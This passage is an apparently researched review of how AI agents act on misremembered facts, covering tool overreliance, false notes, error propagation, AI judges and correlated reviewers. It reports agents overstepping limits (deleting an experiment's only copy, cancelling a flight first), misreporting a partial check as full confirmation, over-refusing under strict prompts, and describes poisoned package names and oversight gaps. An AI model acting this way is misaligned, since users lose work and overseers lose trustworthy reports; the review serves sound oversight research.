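| Operating-system commands | At most about 5% | 36.7% |
| Simulated robot arms | At most about 5% | 94.9% |

Each of the two upper limits is the share left after subtracting the published shares for other categories. The main text lists the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but one caption lists the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

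False assumptions look like a minor cause of failure here, but the way the tasks were selected made that result likely. The web and operating-system tasks were longer versions of tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. If a short task depended on a fact that the model had wrong, the model would usually have failed the task, and the team would have left it out.

The labels also make false assumptions look rarer than they are. The seven categories can overlap, but the published shares add up to 100%, so each failure apparently got only one label. A bad plan based on a false assumption could easily have been labeled a planning error. But some of the failures labeled as false assumptions had little to do with stored facts. In one, the agent misread "126 records found" on a shop's website as the number of customer reviews.

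Newer models also seem to fail mostly for reasons other than false memories. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks. In the annotated low-scoring runs by the three best models, reasoning failures made up 59–79% of each model's failures. But the companies were fictional and the documents were new, so the models had no stored facts about them to get wrong. Agents have many more opportunities to rely on a false memory when their work involves real places, laws and software.

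Wrong recall therefore probably causes only a minority of agents' failures, but these studies cannot show how small a minority. They also start from visible failures, so they would miss the 03:30 booking if a benchmark's checker accepted it and counted the run as a success.

### Seeing a warning and carrying on

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failures, so they couldn't tell how often agents do act on contradicting evidence. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers successes as well. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a contradictory record or a broken tool, that should lead the agent to decline or ask for clarification.

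The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, with an average of 28%.

For three of the kinds, the agent could discover the problem only from a tool's result. The 1,637 runs on these tasks ended as follows:

- In 62.6%, the agent correctly stopped or asked.
- In 27.6%, a tool result revealed the problem and the agent went ahead anyway.
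- In 8.6%, the problem never came to light.
- In 1.2%, the agent acted before it could have seen the problem.

So agents acted on the warning more often than not, which the collection of failures couldn't have shown. But in 74% of the runs that went wrong, the warning was in a tool result.

The stronger models rarely missed the warning altogether. For the GPT-5 family, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the problem stayed hidden in at most 3.1% of runs, compared with 8–20% for the other models. The stronger models mostly had the information they needed, and failed because they didn't act on it.

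These agents had no stored belief about the records they were reading. An agent that is already confident in a false belief might be more likely to explain away a contradiction, so its results could be worse.

A successful check can mislead an agent. In one case, models had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with location data. Two location entries were about 7 km apart but within 10 minutes of each other, which isn't plausible for someone on foot. None of the models challenged the data (the paper counts eleven models but lists ten). Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only the times, then reported that everything was "in full alignment".

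The case is a little weaker than it first seems, because 7 km in 10 minutes is 42 km/h, a normal speed for a car, and some models did suggest that the user was in transit. But Gemini's mistake would be serious in any setting. It treated a tool's approval as covering something the tool had never checked, just as the Kathmandu agent might treat the calendar's confirmation as proof that the time was right.

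Models were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. Some acted before noticing the problem. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the agent to check that the request was clear and consistent, never to guess missing details, and to stop if a check failed. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs. But Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 18.8%. A general instruction to be careful can therefore make an already cautious model perform worse.

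### When a false name becomes a command

A coding agent can act directly on a false memory. For example, an agent that needs a software package for handling time zones might recall a plausible name that doesn't belong to any real package, then run the command to install it. Spracklen and colleagues studied such invented package names in 2025.

Normally the installation fails and the error message exposes the mistake. The same happens when a database agent queries a "created_at" column that doesn't exist. In both cases the computer has in effect checked the fact automatically, whereas a calendar accepts a wrong time without an error. Even a clear error may not lead the agent to fix its mistake. In the database example, it goes on to invent similar column names.

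If somebody has registered a package name that an agent invented, the installation succeeds instead of exposing the error. This seems to confirm the agent's memory and puts a stranger's code on the machine. Searching for the name wouldn't protect the agent, because the search would find the stranger's package. The agent would need to check who published the package and whether its project calls for it.

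An attacker has to register the name before an agent requests it. That is practical only if models tend to repeat the same invented names, so a consistent error is more dangerous here than a random one.

### How to isolate the effect of recall

None of the agent studies above changed what a model remembered and then watched what it did. Slocum and colleagues did the first part, but their published examples are single answers. A more direct experiment could work like this:

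1. Choose a fact that the model reliably gets right and that a task depends on, such as Kathmandu's offset.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents that give a false value. Train a second copy on similar documents that give the true one.
3. Have both copies do the same tasks many times, with a search tool available.
4. In some of the runs, let a tool result reveal the true value partway through.
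5. Compare the full trajectories.

Without the second copy, an agent that the training had made worse at its job overall could look like one misled by a single fact.

The researchers could then count how many agents looked up the offset, how many used the false value, how many corrected it after seeing the true one, and how many warned the user. These counts would measure the conditions for silent contamination in actual work. They would also show whether a false fact makes an agent less likely to search, which is hard to see from failed runs alone.

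Comparing the failure rates would give the false fact's total effect, without anyone having to decide which step was to blame. Suppose the copy with the false fact fails 45% of 200 runs and the other copy fails 15% of 200. The false fact would then add 30 percentage points to the failure rate, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points if the runs are independent. The experiment would need many different facts and tasks, though, because 200 runs of one booking would be weak evidence about other work.

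For errors a model already has, researchers could instead add the correct value to the prompt in half of the runs. The prompt in the other half should contain an unrelated true fact of similar length, so that prompt length can't account for part of the difference.

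## Do tools, notes and other agents remove false beliefs?

The Kathmandu booking went wrong because the agent never looked up the offset. A web search, or a line of code that looked up "Asia/Kathmandu" in a time-zone library, would very probably have returned UTC+5:45. Many agents have tools like these, so perhaps most false memories don't last long.

Tools sometimes remove false beliefs. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to name the castle in the home city of the band that made *Never Too Loud*. From memory, the model answered the Tower of London. With a search tool, it got three empty results, refined its query, found that the band was Danko Jones from Toronto, and correctly answered Casa Loma.

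In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on a larger scale. They asked models hard questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-ups each. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge opened and checked the sources. A claim failed if the judge couldn't confirm the source or the source didn't support the claim. In programming, an answer failed if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

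| Failure rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average of the four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, average of the four subjects | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Opus, research questions: bad reference | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Opus, research questions: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, research questions: bad reference | 28.1% | 6.4% |
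| GPT-5.2, research questions: source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references but did less to reduce claims that went beyond their source, partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Opus did slightly worse with search in programming (29.0%, against 25.7% without it), as did GPT-5.2 in law (35.6% against 33.5%), though differences this small could be due to chance.

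These figures probably overstate how many false beliefs search removed. An unsupported claim can still be true, and a model without search has to cite its sources from memory, which is hard even when it has the fact right.

### When memory and a tool disagree

Suppose a model's memory is right on a share $m$ of questions and a tool is right on a share $t$, independently of each other. If the model always follows the tool, it corrects a false memory on $(1-m)t$ of the questions and gives up a true one on $m(1-t)$. The net gain is

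$$(1-m)\,t - m\,(1-t) = t - m$$

so following the tool helps only if the tool is more reliable than the memory. If memory is right 80% of the time and search 95%, the model corrects 19% of its answers and spoils 4%. For well-known facts that it gets right 98% of the time, it corrects 1.9% and spoils 4.9%. To do better than this, the model has to recognise when the tool is wrong.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents can do that. They gave 14 models three tools and falsified the results:

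- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model had rewritten the real search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
- **Sub-agent.** The models relied on another AI's summaries of papers and novels, in which one main claim was false.
- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The team multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

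The *adoption rate* is how often the false content ended up in the final answer, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. The *override rate* is the same rate, counting only questions the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

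All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading falsified search results. Even when the results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

The team also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the search questions. These models adopted the false answer about half the time and gave up correct answers in 33–40% of cases. The problem isn't limited to small models, though the newest models may resist false answers better.

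The same trust helps a lot when the tool is right. The six models used for further tests averaged about 53% accuracy on the search questions without tools and 94% with correct search results. But plausible false results misled the same models 75% of the time.

This seems to conflict with the failed runs in which agents did not use contradicting evidence. The difference is probably that a search result answers a question the agent has just asked, while the evidence in those runs often appeared in passing. An agent that searched for Kathmandu's UTC offset would probably accept 5:45, but it could still overlook "09:15 in Kathmandu" in a booking confirmation.

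#### Noticing the conflict without reporting it

When agents adopted false content from search or the code executor, only 4.2% of their final answers warned the user. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5%.

In the code runs where two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a false number and gave it to the user, their chains of thought contained a mention of a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time.

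The six models adopted false code output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Search results showed no such gap. The gap for code output may arise because models do their own arithmetic when a user gives them a number but not when a program does. However, the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool available.

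#### Telling the agent to be careful

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions based on these observations. *Compare* told the model to check tool results against its own knowledge and the task. *Verify* told it to investigate conflicts with more tool calls. *Disclose* told it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer.

| Instruction | Search: false answer adopted | Search: accuracy with true results | Sub-agent: false claim adopted | Code: false number adopted |
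|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

For search, the compare instruction lowered adoption of false results by 7.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were true. Even if every false answer avoided became a right one, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than $3.3/(3.3+7.8)$, or about 30%, of search results were false. The verify instruction lowered adoption slightly less but did not lower accuracy, so it is the better default.

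None of the three came close to solving the problem. Labelling the search results as having low reliability didn't either, since the models still adopted 70.3% of the false answers. Training produced small and inconsistent gains. But a simple classifier using the internal states of the three models tested could tell true code output from false almost perfectly, so the models evidently had information about the conflict that they didn't use.

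#### Errors that tools make on their own

Yang and colleagues deliberately falsified the tool results, so their rates don't show how often ordinary tools do harm. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the natural errors of tools that read text, detect objects and measure depth in images. They asked Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other calls did not change whether the answer was right, although some may have helped later.

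In a smaller sample, the team looked at cases where the tool was wrong and the model had been right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these 309 cases (13.9%). This estimate is rough because an AI model judged whether the tools were right, and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls. The rate is also far lower than the override rates above, probably because a tool's natural error often doesn't affect the answer, while Yang and colleagues falsified the part that affected it.

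A tool result that clearly contradicted the picture had a much larger effect. The model put the probability that an object was visible at 99.3% when the tool reported finding it, but at 14.2% when the tool falsely reported that it wasn't there. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the lower figure only to 46.1%. Liu and colleagues therefore built a small program that decides whether to make each tool call. It cut calls by more than half with little change in accuracy, but it can't detect false results.

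The experiments with images provide little evidence about stored facts, since the models were judging something they had been shown. Żywot and colleagues describe two cases that do involve memory. In one, Qwen3-8B recalled the right value of an identifier, but its search sub-agent returned a different value, which a coding sub-agent used to calculate the final answer. In the other, the searches found nothing, and the model gave no answer to a question it could answer correctly from memory.

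The scores fit these examples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, direct access to tools lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 6.5 points. The test used only 198 GPQA questions, so any one of these drops could be chance, but four in the same direction are more convincing. The same tools raised accuracy on GAIA, which requires looking things up.

### False beliefs in an agent's notes

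A model can work with only a limited amount of text, called its context, at one time. Agents on long jobs therefore often save notes to files and reread them later, so a false belief in those notes can outlast the conversation in which it arose.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned task and spent 30 hours exploring. Every hour the team reset the conversation and the island, so only the agents' files carried over.

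The team then gave each agent one-hour tasks and compared it with copies with blank notes. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the copies. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any of the copies.

Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly noted that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably and that throwing them works better. The team erased every mention of this belief from the agent's files, then ran the original and edited versions five times each. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

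This is unusually good causal evidence because the two versions had the same weights, task and island, and differed only in the notes about one belief. Researchers studying failed runs have to work out afterwards which mistake was to blame, but here they removed the suspected cause and the result improved. Deleting notes does not help in general. When the team erased from another agent's files a true technique for making extra blocks, that agent's average number of five-block towers fell from six to two.

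The five runs all tested a single agent's memory, so they don't show how often false notes do harm. The edit removed both the false claim and the advice to throw, and either could have held the agent back. The most important limit is that the agent formed this belief on the island, not in pretraining, and read it as text at the start of each session. Researchers can delete text much more cleanly than they can remove a fact from a model's weights.

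The experiment nonetheless shows how a misremembered fact could become harder to correct. If the Kathmandu agent writes "Nepal: UTC+5:30" in its notes, it will read that entry in next week's session and may assume it checked the offset earlier. It could then use the wrong offset every time, even if its model would recall the correct one on most attempts.

A false note can also prevent its own correction, because an agent that believes placing doesn't work has little reason to try it. Another agent on the island recorded that the rock couldn't be placed and discovered the mistake only when it happened to try again at a greater height. If an agent retests a belief in a share $\varepsilon$ of its sessions and each test exposes the error, the belief lasts $1/\varepsilon$ sessions on average, or 20 sessions if $\varepsilon$ is 5%.

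Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their notes, since different agents recorded different false beliefs. Sharing should help with mistakes that come from one agent's experience, but it would help much less with mistakes in the model's weights, because thirteen copies of the same model could all wrongly recall 5:30.

### A false figure passes through four agents

Sharing work between agents can also hide where a claim came from. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false figures through a chain of agents that wrote financial reports. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it. Their example is a false value for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion:

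1. **Raw fact.** The Researcher passes on $71.2 billion.
2. **Derived number.** The Analyst calculates from it that costs rose by 8.3% in a year.
3. **Narrative.** The Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions.
4. **Approved conclusion.** The Reviewer, which has no source documents, finds the reasoning sound.

The team inserted 346 false figures into the Researcher's output. GPT-4o, working without the sources, flagged 72.0% of them in that output but only 50.9% in the final text. A program that compared the numbers with reference data caught 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Together, the two methods missed 23.7% of the false figures in the final text. Errors therefore become harder to detect as agents build on them, even for a checker with the right data.

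In another experiment, the team placed a similar program at each handoff. The program compared the numbers with the reference data and reported any corrections to the next agent.

| Handoff | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Singh and Pawar model this as a *Markov process*, in which what happens at each stage depends only on the current state. They multiply the escape rates to predict how many errors survive:

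$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

The measured figure was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to rounding, units and changes in how numbers were written.

But the multiplication is valid only if each rate is the chance that a check misses an error that the earlier checks also missed, and the published results rule this out. If the second check had caught 51.7% of the errors that got past the first, the two together would have caught $75.4 + 0.517 \times 24.6$, or about 88%. All three together caught only 76.9%, so most of the errors the later checks found must have been ones the first had already caught.

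The two later checks raised the share of errors caught by only 1.5 percentage points. An error that escaped the first check had about a 94% chance of escaping the other two, compared with 43% in the model. This makes sense because all three checks used the same method and reference data. A program that can't match "71200" to "$71.2 billion" at one handoff will probably fail to match them at the next.

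By this count, 23.1% of the errors escaped every check, which is more than the 16.2% that survived, probably because some false figures drop out as the agents rewrite the text. Even without any checks, only 60.7% reached the final report. Applying that rate to the 23.1% gives 14.0%, fairly close to the measured 16.2%. The original prediction was close partly because it contained two mistakes in opposite directions.

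The paper also concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, since a single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place. But that check could only detect errors, not correct them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The fall from 91.9% to 67.1% in what the program could find is better evidence for checking early.

A number taken from a company filing is also easier to check than one recalled from memory, because the checker can compare it with the filing. If the Researcher had recalled the figure from its weights, the first check would have required finding a source.

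### Where a check gets its information

A check that agrees with a belief is evidence for it only if the check would have been less likely to agree had the belief been false. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose an agent's offset has an 80% chance of being right, so the odds are 4 to 1. Here are some made-up but reasonable numbers for three checks:

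| Check that agrees with the offset | Chance of agreeing if it is right | Chance of agreeing if it is wrong | New chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the subtraction in code | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Asking a second copy of the model | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Looking up Kathmandu's offset online | 95% | 2% | 99.5% |

A tool, note or other agent can correct a false belief only if it brings in information that doesn't come from that belief. If an agent runs code using a misremembered time-zone offset, the code won't correct the offset, but it could if it got the offset from a time-zone library. An online converter set to the wrong offset, UTC+5:30, would also give the wrong time. Rereading an old note doesn't help if the note came from the same memory, and an AI reviewer may share the agent's error.

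Even a web search isn't always an independent check, since models learn from much the same web that they search. Searching should work best for outdated facts, if newer pages exist and the agent reads them. It should also work well for rare facts that the model failed to learn or recall but a good source states correctly. It is likely to work worst for popular misconceptions, because the pages that misled the model may also top the search results.

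Some independent checks take almost no effort. The manager could ask a colleague what time the invitation shows, since the colleague's calendar doesn't use the agent's offset.

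## Can an overseer catch an honest mistake?

An AI reviewer looking for hidden aims would approve the Kathmandu booking, because the agent has an orderly plan and reports exactly what it did.

An agent that wanted the colleagues to be late would be easier to catch in one respect, because it would recall the right offset, 5:45, but write a different one. A reviewer might find that mismatch in the chain of thought or in the model's internal states, or by asking for the offset when the agent has no reason to lie. An honest mistake involves no such mismatch, because the agent writes the offset it recalls, 5:30. Even a truth probe may not help, since the probes in Slocum and colleagues' experiments often classified planted falsehoods as true.

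The overseer therefore has to know the fact or look it up. This check works whether the agent misremembered or lied, since 5:30 conflicts with a time-zone database in both cases. The agent's motive matters afterwards, when the overseer decides whether to correct one fact or stop trusting the agent.

### Written and unwritten premises

An overseer can look up any premise the agent has written down. Deciding which premises to check is harder, because a long trace may contain dozens of factual claims and the false one looks like the rest.

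If the agent never writes the offset down, the overseer can only check its consequences. A separate program could convert the booking back to Kathmandu time and compare it with the request. A mismatch would show that something is wrong, but not which fact caused it. The check also works only because the manager said what the result should be. Someone who asks for an estimate has no such figure to check the answer against.

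An overseer could ask the agent to list the facts it relied on. That would help, but the agent can leave out facts it used or include ones it didn't.

### How well AI judges find the faulty step

People can't read every trajectory, so developers often have one model check another's work. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges on 693 trajectories from seven agent systems. Of those trajectories, 443 ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The judges saw the question and the trajectory and had to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

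| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 26.8% | 30.5% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 57.6% | 44.9% | 10.3% |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| All | 41.1% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 8.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 13 models. The planning row is the most relevant to wrongly remembered facts, because more than half of its cases were plans that introduced a nonexistent or misleading fact. GPT-5 was the best judge in that row, but it found fewer than a third of the faulty steps.

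Faulty steps were harder to find in long trajectories. GPT-5 found 40.3% of them in trajectories of up to five steps, but only 23.9% in those with eleven or more. Showing it the trajectory one step at a time raised its overall accuracy to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

Liu and colleagues' selection of runs affects these scores. They dropped runs that gave no answer or had only one or two steps, then dropped every run on which four AI judges fully agreed. The second filter removed the easy cases, so judges should do better on ordinary work. But it would also have removed any run in which all four judges believed the same false fact and approved the result, and those are the errors an AI overseer is least likely to catch.

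In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used longer runs, typically about 30 steps, in which people had marked the first mistake. Six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the exact step in 7–27% of failed software runs and 23–32% of failed command-line runs. GPT-5.5's score on the software runs rose from 22% to 49% when answers within three steps counted as correct, which may be close enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

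The judges seemed much better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but their best scores were only slightly above what flagging every run would have scored. The scores are F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. On the command-line runs, three quarters of which had failed, the best judge scored 88%, and flagging every run would have scored 86%. On the software runs, flagging every run would have scored 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs but also about 55% of the successful ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and 17% of the successful ones.

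The newest models may well be better judges, but a better score on this test wouldn't necessarily mean they catch false memories. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Nothing in the Kathmandu run contradicts the wrong offset of 5:30, so it might not count as a mistake under that rule.

Scout, a small model trained on the human labels, located mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, which suggests that training can improve this skill. When Scout picked the best of an agent's several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts can't help if they all use the same wrong offset.

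#### Catching an error before the step runs

All of these judges read finished runs. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead checked each action before the agent took it. They used past runs to build a graph of which actions had followed which, and trained a small network to recognise likely errors, such as repeating an action or attempting one too early. The agent received a warning and could choose again. This improved the pass rate by an average of 14.7% across four simulated environments, including household chores and travel planning.

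General-purpose models were much worse at the diagnosis. On one agent's household tasks, the network labelled 64% of the actions correctly, a simple classifier based on word frequencies 58%, and GPT-4o 32%. But the method learns which patterns of action lead to failure, and creating a calendar event is a normal action. If earlier bookings with the wrong offset had been recorded as successes, the graph would make the next one look safe.

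### Looking up every step

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that does check facts. It works through a chain of thought as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and keep those that make a checkable claim.
2. Work out which earlier sentences each claim relies on.
3. Search the web for evidence for and against the factual claims.
4. Translate the inferences into formal logic and have a solver check whether they follow.

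If the sources conflict, or the search finds none, ReasonDiag flags the claim as an error. It was designed this way because a missed error can force the user to search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm adds only one extra check.

On 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right, so a user has to check about three flags to find one real error. GPT-5, simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The test doesn't show how many of ReasonDiag's wrong flags came from failed searches, because the logic solver also flags any small unstated assumption.

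The rule about missing sources probably flags rare facts most often, since fewer pages mention them. Models are also worst at recalling rare facts, so those flags may be worth the extra work. A popular misconception could still pass, as with any web search.

One case from the user study shows why it helps to trace a claim back to where it first appears. A model had to find how many times a New York Yankees player batted in the 1977 season. It first gave the relevant statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later it restated them as facts without having found new evidence. Someone who read only the later steps would not have known that the numbers began as a guess.

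### Reviewers that share the mistake

A reviewer without a search tool has to rely on its own memory, and may have learned the same false fact from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

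More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because strong models mostly fail on questions with a misleading option or a faulty answer key. But an overseer can't count on two strong models making different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure of similarity:

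$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

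The team then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Newer studies find the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

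Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

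People disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The correlation could be higher or lower for facts that are not open to interpretation, such as Kathmandu's offset.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two AI reviewers each accept 20% of the false facts they see. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the share of false claims that two reviewers both accept:

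$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The reviewers wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both shares equal $p$, the second reviewer catches a fraction $(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of what the first one misses. Out of 1,000 false facts, the first reviewer lets 200 through, and the second does the following:

| Correlation | Caught by the second reviewer | Still missed |
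|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 112 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 136 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

A correlation of 0.3 sounds low, but it more than doubles the number of false facts that get past both reviewers.

More reviewers may not help much, depending on where the correlation comes from. Suppose that every available model accepts the same 70 of the 1,000 false facts, and that each reviewer independently accepts 14% of the rest. This also gives an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3. Two reviewers together then miss 88 false facts and three miss about 72, but adding more reviewers can't reduce the number below 70. Outdated facts could easily be among those 70 if all the models were trained before the facts changed.

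Suppose an agent and a single reviewer each have 5% of facts wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The reviewer is then wrong about 33.5% of the facts the agent has wrong, rather than the 5% expected if their errors were independent. It may still object if it remembers a different wrong value, but its overall accuracy of 95% would badly overstate its chance of noticing the agent's mistakes.

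#### A different model, or a better one?

Choosing a reviewer from another company may do little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using classifiers that detect whether a model's internal state represents a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

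In the made-up example, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would leave 72 of the 1,000 false facts undetected instead of 88. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 and halving each reviewer's error rate would leave 37. So a more accurate reviewer is usually the better choice, unless its errors overlap much more with the agent's.

Gorbett and colleagues also used a test that needs no answer key. They showed each reviewer model a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two reviewers accept both statements, they must share an error. The test is useful for finding inconsistent reviewers, but one that consistently misremembers the offset would accept "Kathmandu is at UTC+5:30", reject the opposite and pass.

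### Designing the checks

In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the most direct remedy was most often to record sources. An agent could label every premise as coming from the user, a tool or its own memory. But the agent's label could be wrong, so ordinary software should attach it where possible, by linking a value to the tool result that contained it.

An even better design removes the agent's need to remember the fact. If the calendar tool accepts "09:00, Asia/Kathmandu" and does the conversion, the agent never needs the offset. If a tool must take an offset, it can require the agent to enter it as a separate value. The tool then does the subtraction, so the offset the agent entered is certain to be the one that determined the result. But somebody has to build this for each kind of fact, and nobody will think of them all.

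Looking up every remembered fact would slow the agent down and produce many false alarms, so it makes sense to check most strictly before actions that can't be undone. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk.

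An overseer therefore can't rely on an agent to ask for a check before it does something dangerous. A keyword search isn't enough either, because it missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Tools that delete files, send money or contact people could always require a source for each important premise. Tools can also make some actions reversible, for example by moving files to a recycling bin or saving invitations as drafts. Both approaches cause delays, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

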